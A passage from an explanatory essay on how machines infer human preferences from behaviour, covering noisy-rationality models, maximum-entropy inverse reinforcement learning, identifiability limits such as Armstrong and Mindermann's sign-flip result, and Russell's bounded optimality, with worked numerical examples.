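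| Human model | Chance of a visit if she prefers doughnuts | Chance of a visit if she prefers the café | Posterior for doughnuts after three visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, $\beta = 5$ | 0.993 | 0.007 | over 99.9999% |
| Noisy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 95% |
| Noisy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.525 | 0.475 | 57% |
| Temptation makes visits equally likely | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% |

The three visits are the same in every row. A machine that thinks her nearly infallible is all but certain after three mornings, and one that thinks her erratic has learned very little. In the last row, the smell of frying draws her in on 80 per cent of mornings whatever she prefers, so the odds never move. (Explicit models of temptation look for other evidence to break the tie.)

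A contrary choice cancels one earlier choice. If she walks on to the café on the fourth morning, the odds at $\beta = 1$ drop from 20 to 7.4, the same as after two visits.

The same human model also predicts what she will do next. The machine averages the predictions from each hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. At $\beta = 1$, after three visits, the predicted probability that she goes into the shop tomorrow is 0.71. This is much lower than the posterior probability of the leading hypothesis about what she wants, because the model assumes she misses the better option on about a quarter of her mornings.

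### Where the exponential comes from

The formula builds on a 1959 proposal by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a positive number representing its desirability. The ratio between the probabilities of two options therefore stays the same whatever else is on offer. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that if desirability is an exponential function of reward, Luce's rule becomes the noisy-rationality rule with $\beta$ set to 1.

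Economists arrived at the same formula to explain choices between, say, the bus and the car. Daniel McFadden showed that it follows if a random amount, drawn from a bell-like curve called an extreme value distribution, is added to each option's value and the person takes the option with the highest total. An economist can interpret the random amount as something that matters to the person but that nobody measured. The café lover who goes into the doughnut shop on Tuesday may be meeting a friend there, in which case she has made no mistake. A psychologist may interpret the same visit as a slip. Both interpretations lead to the same predictions, but a helpful machine would leave her alone in the first case and mention the café in the second.

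Chris Baker, Joshua Tenenbaum and Rebecca Saxe introduced the rule to the study of how people understand each other. In their 2007 model of "inverse planning", an observer assumes that other people are noisily rational planners and infers their goals by Bayesian updating. Ho and Griffiths review experiments in which adults, children and even infants interpret someone's behaviour by considering the person's goals and the effort needed to reach them. These experiments are good evidence about how people interpret behaviour but weaker evidence about how they choose, because people could all share a theory that slightly overstates how rational they are.

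The version that robotics adopted came from Carnegie Mellon University. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked with whole paths instead of single actions. They described each path by its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and took its reward to be a weighted sum of them. Earlier work by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had shown that a machine whose paths have the same average features as a person's earns the same reward as she does, whatever her weights are. But many different mixtures of paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the greatest *entropy*, meaning the most spread-out one that still fits, since any other would favour some paths for no reason in the data. The result is

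$$P(\text{path} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $f$ counts the path's features, $\theta$ holds the weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To fit the weights, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the person's paths than in the model's, lowers the weight of any feature that is less common, and stops when the averages agree.

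The exponential comes from an observer who assumes no more than the averages show, and the derivation makes no claim about the person's mind. The guarantee that comes with it is similarly limited. A machine that matches the person's averages will do as well as she did by her own standards, but no better. If the walker gives in to temptation and visits the doughnut shop on half her mornings, the machine will take her there on half of them too. That is enough for an imitator, but an assistant needs the right weights, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

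Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, collected over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and tried to predict the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that picks the fastest route and 77.7 per cent for the best rival IRL method. The gains over the rivals were statistically significant but small. The study tested route prediction and did not ask the drivers whether the fitted weights matched what they cared about.

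That closest rival applied the exponential rule at each junction, as in the formula for $P(a \mid s,\theta)$ above. The two versions agree for a single choice but differ over a sequence. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and the driver first either turns onto route 3 or continues to a fork between routes 1 and 2. The path version gives each route a probability of one third, while the junction version gives route 3 one half and the others a quarter each. The junction version's probabilities also change for the drive home, when the forks come in a different order. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a fault because the most rewarding plan may not be the most probable one.

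The path version also has a fault when actions have random outcomes. The 2008 paper handles these with an approximation that weights each action by the average of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over what might follow. If she must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a coin toss for +3 or −3, the weights are $e^1 = 2.7$ and $(e^3+e^{-3})/2 = 10.1$, so the model predicts that she will gamble 79 per cent of the time, although the gamble is worth 0 on average. In effect, it treats the outcome of the toss as partly her choice, and an observer who relied on it would misread ordinary caution. In 2010, Ziebart and two colleagues published a version based on what they called causal entropy, which removes the problem. The original is still in everyday use. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches it, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds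 on it.

### A price for thinking

The exponential is a convenient description, and it is also a candidate theory of bounded rationality because Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived it from an account of limited thinking.

They start with a *default policy* $p_0$, which is what the person would do without giving the matter any thought. Thinking moves her from $p_0$ to some other policy $p$, and the further she moves, the more it costs. She chooses $p$ to make this as large as possible:

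$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,D(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The first term is the average value of her choice. In the second, $1/\beta$ is the price of information and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is the average, over the choices she makes under $p$, of the logarithm of $p(x)/p_0(x)$. To find the best $p$, set the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ equal to a constant, since the probabilities have to add up to one. This gives $U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)} = \text{constant}$, and therefore

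$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}$$

If thinking takes no effort, $\beta$ is infinite and she always takes the best option, but if it takes too much effort to do at all, $\beta$ is zero and she follows the default. Noisy rationality is the special case in which all options are equally likely under the default.

Suppose habit alone would take the walker into the doughnut shop on 80 per cent of mornings, although the café is worth 1 more to her, and that $\beta = 1$. The formula gives the shop a weight of 0.8 and the café a weight of $0.2 \times e = 0.54$, so she goes into the shop on about 60 per cent of mornings. If the café counts as 1 and the shop as 0, her choices are worth 0.40 on average, with a thinking penalty of 0.11, for a net 0.30. Following the habit blindly would be worth 0.20. Going to the café every day would be worth 1, but with a penalty of 1.61 for overriding the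 habit completely.

A machine whose model includes the habit gives each shop visit less weight, so three visits raise its probability for "prefers doughnuts" to 78 per cent instead of 95. A machine that uses the ordinary rule with $\beta = 1$ treats any majority of shop visits as evidence for doughnuts. Because the person will keep choosing the shop more often than not, the probability this machine assigns to the wrong answer will keep rising.

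Ortega and Braun justify the logarithm in the cost from three assumptions. The cost of moving from one state of information to a narrower one depends only on the probability of the second given the first, costs add up over successive steps, and the cost either always rises or always falls as that probability increases. Only a multiple of the logarithm satisfies all three.

An old objection to theories of this sort is that working out the best trade-off between thinking and acting is harder than just looking for the best option, so the theory seems to require more of limited minds than of unlimited ones. Ortega and Braun reply that a person doesn't solve this problem. She looks at options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when her time runs out. The observer then sees choices that resemble the formula, with $\beta$ corresponding to the number of options she looked at. This is close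 to Simon's satisficing. In their example, with ten possible values and a penalty of 0.02 for each look, the best number of looks is about 35. However, the theorem behind the comparison guarantees a close match only when the number of looks is large, and by then both the search and the formula give the best option nearly every time. For a hurried person, whom the theory is supposed to describe, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything.

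The derivation gives noisy rationality a meaning by explaining what $\beta$ measures, why serious mistakes should be rarer than minor ones, and where habits belong in the formula. But it doesn't show that people's mental effort has this form. In the formula, effort depends only on how far her choice probabilities move, so a decision that needs an hour of arithmetic takes as much effort as one that needs a glance if both shift the probabilities equally. Ortega and Braun leave for later work the link between this effort and the time and memory that real computations use. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) accordingly treats the trade-off as one particular model of bounded rationality among others.

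The derivation also gives no reason to hold $\beta$ constant. Ortega and Braun note that a new set of options may change both the default and $\beta$, and their version for sequences of decisions allows a different $\beta$ at every step. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024), a Berkeley paper, follows this up by making $\beta$ a function of the state, so the same person can be reliable in one situation and erratic in another.

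A person with limited attention who makes a sequence of choices may also plan around her own mistakes. In *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024) imagine a captain who can sail to port A, worth 10, port B, worth 5, or port C, worth 1. The direct course to A runs past waters where the captain would lose 100. The captain is tired, knows that the steering may slip, and heads for B. Standard IRL assumes that the captain's course is the best one available, but under the true rewards the best course leads to A. It therefore rules out the true rewards, however many voyages it is given. Treating each single action as noisily rational can also go wrong here if it scores actions as though the captain will steer perfectly afterward, because the captain chose B to allow for steering mistakes.

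### Three doors into one shop

Luce's rule treats every option as separate. Suppose the walker likes the shop and the café equally, so the rule gives each a probability of one half. If the shop then adds two more doors, there are three ways into the shop and one into the café, all equally good, and the rule predicts that she will go to the shop on 75 per cent of mornings. Economists noticed this *duplicates problem* soon after Luce published.

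In robotics the problem is hard to avoid. The options are often movements through space, and for almost any movement there are countless others that differ from it by a hair. Some regions hold far more of these near-copies than others, for instance because an obstacle or the limit of a joint leaves little room. Bobu and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Dragan, proposed a correction called LESS. It divides the weight of each path by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

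$$p(\xi) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi}$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, $R$ is its reward, and $s$ is a similarity score that is highest for paths with identical features and decreases as the features diverge. Each of the three doors gets a third of the weight, so the walker's odds are even again.

An online experiment with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check, compared the predictions of noisy rationality and LESS. Everyone saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and picked a route from start to goal. One group chose between two equally short routes, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group saw the same two routes plus two more on the right that were just as short. Noisy rationality predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, while LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent.

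The result differed from the noisy-rationality prediction by a statistically significant amount, but not from the LESS prediction. However, this second group had only 37 members, so the 41 per cent has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and a prediction of one third would have passed the same test. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted. The study is decent evidence that near-duplicates don't count in full, but it doesn't establish how much they count.

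For value learning, the more important effect is on what the machine infers. If a person demonstrates a path that has many near-copies, noisy rationality gives that path a low probability under every reward function that favours it, so the machine learns too little from it. The machine learns too much from a path with few near-copies. In simulations with eight reward functions and 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, the machine recovered the reward better when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations, whether that was LESS or noisy rationality. The correction therefore helps only to the extent that people choose as LESS predicts, and the evidence that they do comes from the online study.

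A last test used a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it by hand to carry a mug close to a table, away from a laptop, or away from their own bodies. A computer can't list every movement of such an arm, so it has to compare each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and a different sample may lead to a different conclusion about the person's reward function. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than noisy rationality with samples of 10, 30 or 100 alternatives. With 300 or 1,000 there was no difference. When Bobu and colleagues pooled the demonstrations of all twelve people, noisy rationality was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true reward functions, so the test measured only whether the conclusions were consistent, not whether they were correct.

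### Mistakes that come back every morning

The other problem is that the posterior multiplies the probabilities of individual choices, which assumes that they are independent given the reward. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a man who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and he cares only about getting there, but he has taken route A for four days. Most people would predict route A on the fifth day. The noisy rationality model still gives B the highest probability, because the reward is known and fixed, so his earlier choices don't change the prediction.

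Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead. If $J(\pi)$ is the long-run value of policy $\pi$, then

$$p(\pi) \;\propto\; e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

In this model, a person settles on a policy, or way of acting, and sticks to it. The person is more likely to settle on a good policy than a bad one. The machine starts with this probability distribution over policies and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes what the person does. After the person has taken route A for four days, policies that favour route A have most of the probability, so the machine predicts route A.

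The change affects inferences about rewards as well as predictions of actions. Suppose the walker settled on a morning habit once, with the odds that $\beta = 1$ gives for a single choice, and has followed it without fail ever since. The probability that she prefers doughnuts rises to 73 per cent after her first visit to the shop. It stays there after her second and third visits, which add no evidence because they were certain once the habit was set. Noisy rationality would put the probability at 95 per cent, because it treats the three visits as separate decisions.

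A distribution over all possible policies is too large to write down. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers, where each list yields a different policy. They train the network so that its policies earn high reward while remaining as varied as possible. They then use games played by 50,000 of these policies to train a second network to predict a player's next action from everything the player has done so far.

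They tested the method on Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soup. They used existing recordings of people playing together in three kitchen layouts, in games of about three minutes. They compared the method with a model trained to imitate other recorded players, a program trained to play as well as possible, and noisy rationality. In all three kitchens, neither noisy rationality nor the program predicted people's actions better than random guessing. The policy model predicted almost as well as the imitation model, although it had seen no human play before the game it was predicting.

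Laidlaw and Dragan qualify the comparison with random guessing in an appendix. Most of the recorded actions are pauses, so a model can score well mainly by predicting that people will stand still. For this reason, a version of the policy model that had no information about the reward seemed to do about as well as the full model. With the pauses removed, that version did badly and noisy rationality improved. The policy model and the imitation model still did better than noisy rationality, and the imitation model was slightly more accurate than the policy model. So knowing the reward helps predict what people do, as does allowing for their habits, but noisy rationality is more useful in that kitchen than the headline result suggests.

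Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners on each human model and paired them with a simulated player that imitated recorded people. Partners trained on the policy model did consistently better than those trained on the noisy rationality model. Giving the partner a memory of the human's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising because the policy model's purpose is to adapt to the individual. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with memory are hard to train.

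All these tests used a known reward, which was soup. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a human model which can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the reward when it is unknown, and that a better predictor should therefore be a better basis for inference. The first claim is convincing, but the second is untested, and they left it to future work. A model that assumes stable habits allows more explanations for why a man always takes route A. He may have settled on a poor route, or he may like the trees along it.

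## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

The man on route A will take it again tomorrow whether he has a poor habit or likes the trees, so watching him for another month won't show which explanation is right. *Identifiability* concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the true reward function. Some of the ambiguity about what people want is harmless, and some disappears once the machine sees them in enough different surroundings. The ambiguity about the man's route may remain unless the machine already knows something about how he decides.

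### Ambiguity that is harmless or that better data can remove

If doughnuts are worth 4 to the walker and the café is worth 5 after accounting for the walk, she behaves just as she would if the values were 40 and 50, or 104 and 105. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this ambiguity *representational* unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. No data can show which set of values is right, but a machine makes the same choices with any of them.

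*Experimental* unidentifiability arises when a person has had no occasion to show a preference. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on a square y along the way. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent now goes to y, then y has value of its own, and the distances roughly indicate how much.

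An experimenter who could build any environment would need few to infer an agent's preferences. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering states in pairs. For every other state, it then offers a choice between that state for certain and a lottery between the best and the worst. If the walker is indifferent between a doughnut and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of her favourite breakfast and a 40 per cent chance of her least favourite, the doughnut lies 60 per cent of the way up her scale. Each round of choices halves the remaining uncertainty about every state at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. The theorem assumes the agent makes the best choice in every environment.

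The assistance game does not remove this ambiguity by itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the game takes place in a single environment, so even a willing teacher may never get a chance to show some of her preferences.

The type of data matters too. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, worked out which reward functions still fit after a machine has seen unlimited data from one environment. They assumed that the machine's model of the human is correct.

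| Unlimited data of this type | Reward functions that still fit |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly rational person | All those with the same best actions |
| Choices of a noisily rational person, with $\beta$ known | Those that differ by potential shaping, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Positive rescalings and, in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |
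| Noisily rational comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the true one, apart from rewards for steps that cannot happen |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because how often someone makes mistakes depends on how much more she values one option than the other. If $\beta = 1$ and she picks one option 73 per cent of the time, the gap in value is 1. If she picks it every time, the machine learns only which one she prefers. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise.

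*Potential shaping* gives each place a number $\Phi$. To the reward for each step it adds the number of the place she reaches and subtracts that of the place she leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the walker's case. Suppose $\Phi = 3$ at the corner halfway to the café and 0 everywhere else. The reward for the first block rises from −1 to 2, and the reward for the second block and the café together falls from 6 to 3. The whole trip is still worth 5, so we can't tell from her choices whether she enjoys the first block or puts up with it. Economists have known this since a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Shaping never changes which actions are best, so an assistant can tolerate this ambiguity.

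Moving reward between outcomes is more dangerous. Suppose the café is shut on half of all mornings and the walker can't tell until she arrives. Allowing for the walk, finding it open is worth 7 to her and finding it shut −1, so setting out is worth 3 on average. A reward function that gives 1 for open and 5 for shut has the same average and predicts the same behaviour. If the café starts opening every day, she should go there, since doughnuts are worth only 4 to her. But a machine using the other reward function would score the trip at 1 and take her to the doughnut shop. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the odds of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average value. The result depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action.

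### When the machine doesn't know how she decides

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the human model is correct. They worked outside CHAI, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They write the human model as a *planner* $p$, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. They also assume the machine knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation can't add anything. The machine must then find a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

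Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So if any planner is allowed as a model of the walker, her visits to the doughnut shop are compatible with her loving doughnuts, hating them or wanting the shop to close.

Three of the pairs that fit are very simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. In the first, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner just returns her habits, so she wants nothing. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so she wants only to do exactly what she does. The third reverses both parts, so that whatever she does has a reward of −1 and her planner picks the action with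 the lowest immediate reward. A machine acting on this reward would try to stop her doing anything she normally does.

The same reversal works on any pair, including the true one. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so someone who perfectly maximises $R$ behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises $-R$. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how opposite wishes can lead to one action with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob can have except four tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has them. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

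A machine that knows only the policy might hope to limit the damage by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. The sign flip provides a short proof. Let $V_R^{\pi}$ be the long-run value, under $R$, of the machine's own policy $\pi$. Its regrets under $R$ and $-R$ always satisfy

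$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The right-hand side is the range from best to worst, so one of the two regrets must be at least half that range. For the walker the range is 1, the difference between the café at 5 and the shop at 4. Whichever place the machine takes her to, its regret is 1 under one of the two reward functions. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 0.5 under both, and it can't guarantee less. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that the worst reward function is the true one.

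### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Similar theorems apply to other kinds of learning, which still work in practice. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but a scientist who favours simple curves usually predicts the next point well. Armstrong and Mindermann make the stronger claim that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem of inferring preferences.

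They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a program for any of the degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. Reversing the true pair takes only two minus signs, so the true pair and its opposite are also about equally simple.

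Both results are theorems for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these additions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann leave what counts as brief to intuition. The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single character 0.

The rest of the claim, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. One argument is that a sensible human model needs a lot of detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the model would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so any particular verdict contains information that isn't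 in the behaviour. If the conjecture is false, the true pair is only as simple as the degenerate pairs. Either way, the opposite of the true pair is just as simple as the true pair, so simplicity alone can't pick out the true reward function.

This argument does not imply that simplicity is useless in physics, as a critic might object. A physicist could also reverse two parts of a good theory so that the changes cancel out, but both theories would make the same predictions, so the physicist would lose nothing by choosing the wrong one. An assistant, however, discards the planner and maximises the reward function, so if that function has the wrong sign, the assistant does as much harm as possible. The essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related distinction: attributing preferences to people serves to satisfy them, which is a different purpose from predicting what they will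 do.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length changes little. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them, such as one pair for her weekdays and another for her weekends.

### Assumptions that restore the inference

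Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that can't be learned from observation. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree when they judge each other's mistakes.

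An observer could look at how Alice reaches her decision. If her reasoning starts from her cards and the odds, she wants the money, and if it starts from Bob's manner, she wants to please him. But this works only if the observer knows what the steps in her reasoning refer to, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a computer program.

A more common assumption is that people are near-optimal. Even a weak version, that they do better than chance at getting what they want, rules out the sign flip. It doesn't rule out the other degenerate accounts, in which a person wants nothing or wants only to do what she does, because she can't do badly in either case. The machine therefore also needs some restriction on rewards, for instance that they depend on where she ends up and not on the action she takes.

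The machine can also start with tasks whose reward it already knows. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that choices alone can't separate a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she discounts the future. But in tennis, an economist can reasonably assign the server a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, then infer her beliefs from how she serves, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs. A machine could learn a model of a person this way and use it on tasks where the reward is unknown, as long as the person makes decisions in a similar way there. A later section describes an experiment that relies on near-optimality and on known rewards.

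Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found that the choice of situation can help too. In their example, an emergency room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of $c$, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of $1-c$. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)c$ from treating and $q(1-c)$ from not treating, so the best rule is to treat whenever $q \geq c$.

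Clear cases reveal nothing about $c$, since any competent doctor treats patients who are certainly ill and sends the others home. Doubtful cases do reveal it. If she treats patients at 20 per cent but not at 15, then $c$ lies between 0.15 and 0.20, and she considers a missed heart attack between 4 and about 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that to find $c$ to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to observe

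$$m \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases close to her threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 74 decisions are enough to find $c$ to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. No method can do better by more than a constant factor.

The result extends to some doctors who are systematically wrong. Suppose a doctor looks only at a patient's blood pressure and heart rate, ignoring the ECG. To a machine that uses the ECG, she seems to treat some patients at a probability of 2 per cent and turn others away at 60 per cent, so no single threshold fits her decisions. If the machine is given the list of data she uses, it can work out the probabilities those data imply and find her threshold as easily as before. Without that information, it can still find the threshold under a further technical condition, but the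 number of decisions it needs grows with $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

These theorems still assume that the doctor makes the best use of whatever data she considers, and that the relationship between those data and heart attacks is known. They also assume that she prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which rules out the sign flip. Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that her decisions are close to the best possible, $c$ cannot be determined, even with unlimited data. Determining it requires some knowledge of the form her mistakes take.

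### Rivals that common sense doesn't exclude

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems are compatible with CHAI's principle that behaviour is evidence of preferences, but they make it conditional on a human model that must come partly from something other than behaviour. They rule out inference without assumptions, which is a limited threat, because nobody seriously believes that the walker minimises her own welfare. It is harder to choose between plausible explanations, such as that she gives in to temptation or that she likes doughnuts. In both, she does better than chance and has an ordinary reward function, so assuming these things doesn't show which explanation is right.

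Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument with what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". In it, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find a reasonable approximation of what she wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open. Better prediction would not help, because even a perfect model of her behaviour only lets the machine imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano doubts that writing one is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

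Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but expects them to fail for designing a city or running a company. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that nobody can realistically eliminate the ambiguity except perhaps in very narrow domains. Christiano's argument applies most strongly to a machine that has to find the whole reward function and then act on it alone. An assistant that keeps asking questions can work with less knowledge of the reward function, although it needs a human model to interpret the answers.

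*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), a preprint, proves that choices alone can't in general separate a person's preferences from her attention and habits. In its model, a person compares two options, and the log-odds that she picks the first are $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the true difference in value, $\beta$ is how much attention she gives to it, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first option. Suppose she picks the first option 55 per cent of the time, which is a log-odds of about 0.2. With no default ($\eta = 0$), she may see clearly that the first option is slightly better ($\beta = 1$, $\Delta = 0.2$), or barely notice that it is much better ($\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta = 2$). She may also have no preference and a small habit ($\Delta = 0$, $\eta = 0.2$). Other measurements may help. In data from a perceptual task, response times carried information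 about the size of the difference that single choices did not.

A more detailed theory of attention can let an observer infer more from choices. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people weigh the benefit of information against the cost of attention. It also assumes that the observer can see some factors that affect only the value of an option and others that affect only the cost of attention. In its benchmark case, which has no hidden differences between people, choices then reveal the cost of attention and part of the person's utility, even if her beliefs are wrong and the observer doesn't know them. Recovering the rest of her utility is much harder without knowing her beliefs. The separation between the two sets of factors is also an assumption, but people can argue about it case by case. For example, a longer queue at the café probably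 changes what a visit is worth, while a smaller sign probably changes only how easily she notices the place.

When several reward functions still fit, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option whose worst result across them is best. This suits a machine that has already narrowed the set to a few plausible reward functions. If the set still contains a reward function and its opposite, as it does for the walker when the human model can be anything, the best the machine can do is toss the coin.

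## Russell's theory of limited reasoning: metareasoning and bounded optimality

An observer who needs a model of how people decide could assume that they decide as well as their limited brains allow. Russell worked on a theory of this kind for machines in the late 1980s and 1990s, long before CHAI existed. A chess program, for example, has to move before its clock runs out, but the usual definition of a rational choice didn't account for time limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, his 2015 grant was to apply the theory's two main ideas, metareasoning and bounded optimality, to value alignment.

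### Four standards, and Simon's alternative

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared four properties that a designer might want a machine to have. Russell repeated the comparison in a more general essay two years later.

A machine with *perfect rationality* always takes the action with the highest expected value given what it has perceived. It must choose instantly, which no real machine can do, though it doesn't need to know everything. An essay in the online magazine Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

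*Calculative rationality* is a weaker standard, which requires the machine to eventually produce the answer that was right when it started thinking. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end meets this standard, though it may take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose a move. Russell and Subramanian thought that most AI theory had aimed at calculative rationality, and that people who built working systems had therefore learned to ignore the theory.

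Under *metalevel rationality*, the machine chooses the best combination of computations and action for each decision, counting the time they take. The British statistician I. J. Good called this "type II rationality". But choosing what to compute also requires computation, and is often harder than the original problem. A chess program that looked for the ideal set of positions to examine would run out of time before it examined any of them.

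*Bounded optimality* applies to whole programs rather than single decisions. The designer looks for the program that would do best overall in the situations the machine is likely to face, among all the programs the machine can run. That program may still sometimes choose badly or think about the wrong thing. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said he had wanted a definition that "would necessarily have a solution". Bounded optimality has one because a finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so at least one must be the best or tied for best.

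Simon had attacked perfect rationality long before this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes his 1955 statement that the task was to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms have the information and computing power to produce. A satisficing person sets a standard in advance, which Simon called her *aspiration level*.

Satisficing can be optimal. Suppose a woman is looking for a flat, each flat's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each viewing reduces her net gain by 0.02. If the best flat she has found is worth $a$, one more viewing would improve on it by $(1-a)^2/2$ on average. This equals 0.02 when $a = 0.8$, so she should take the first flat worth at least 0.8, which will take five viewings on average. If she viewed 100 flats, the best would probably be worth about 0.99, but the viewings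 would reduce her net gain by 2.

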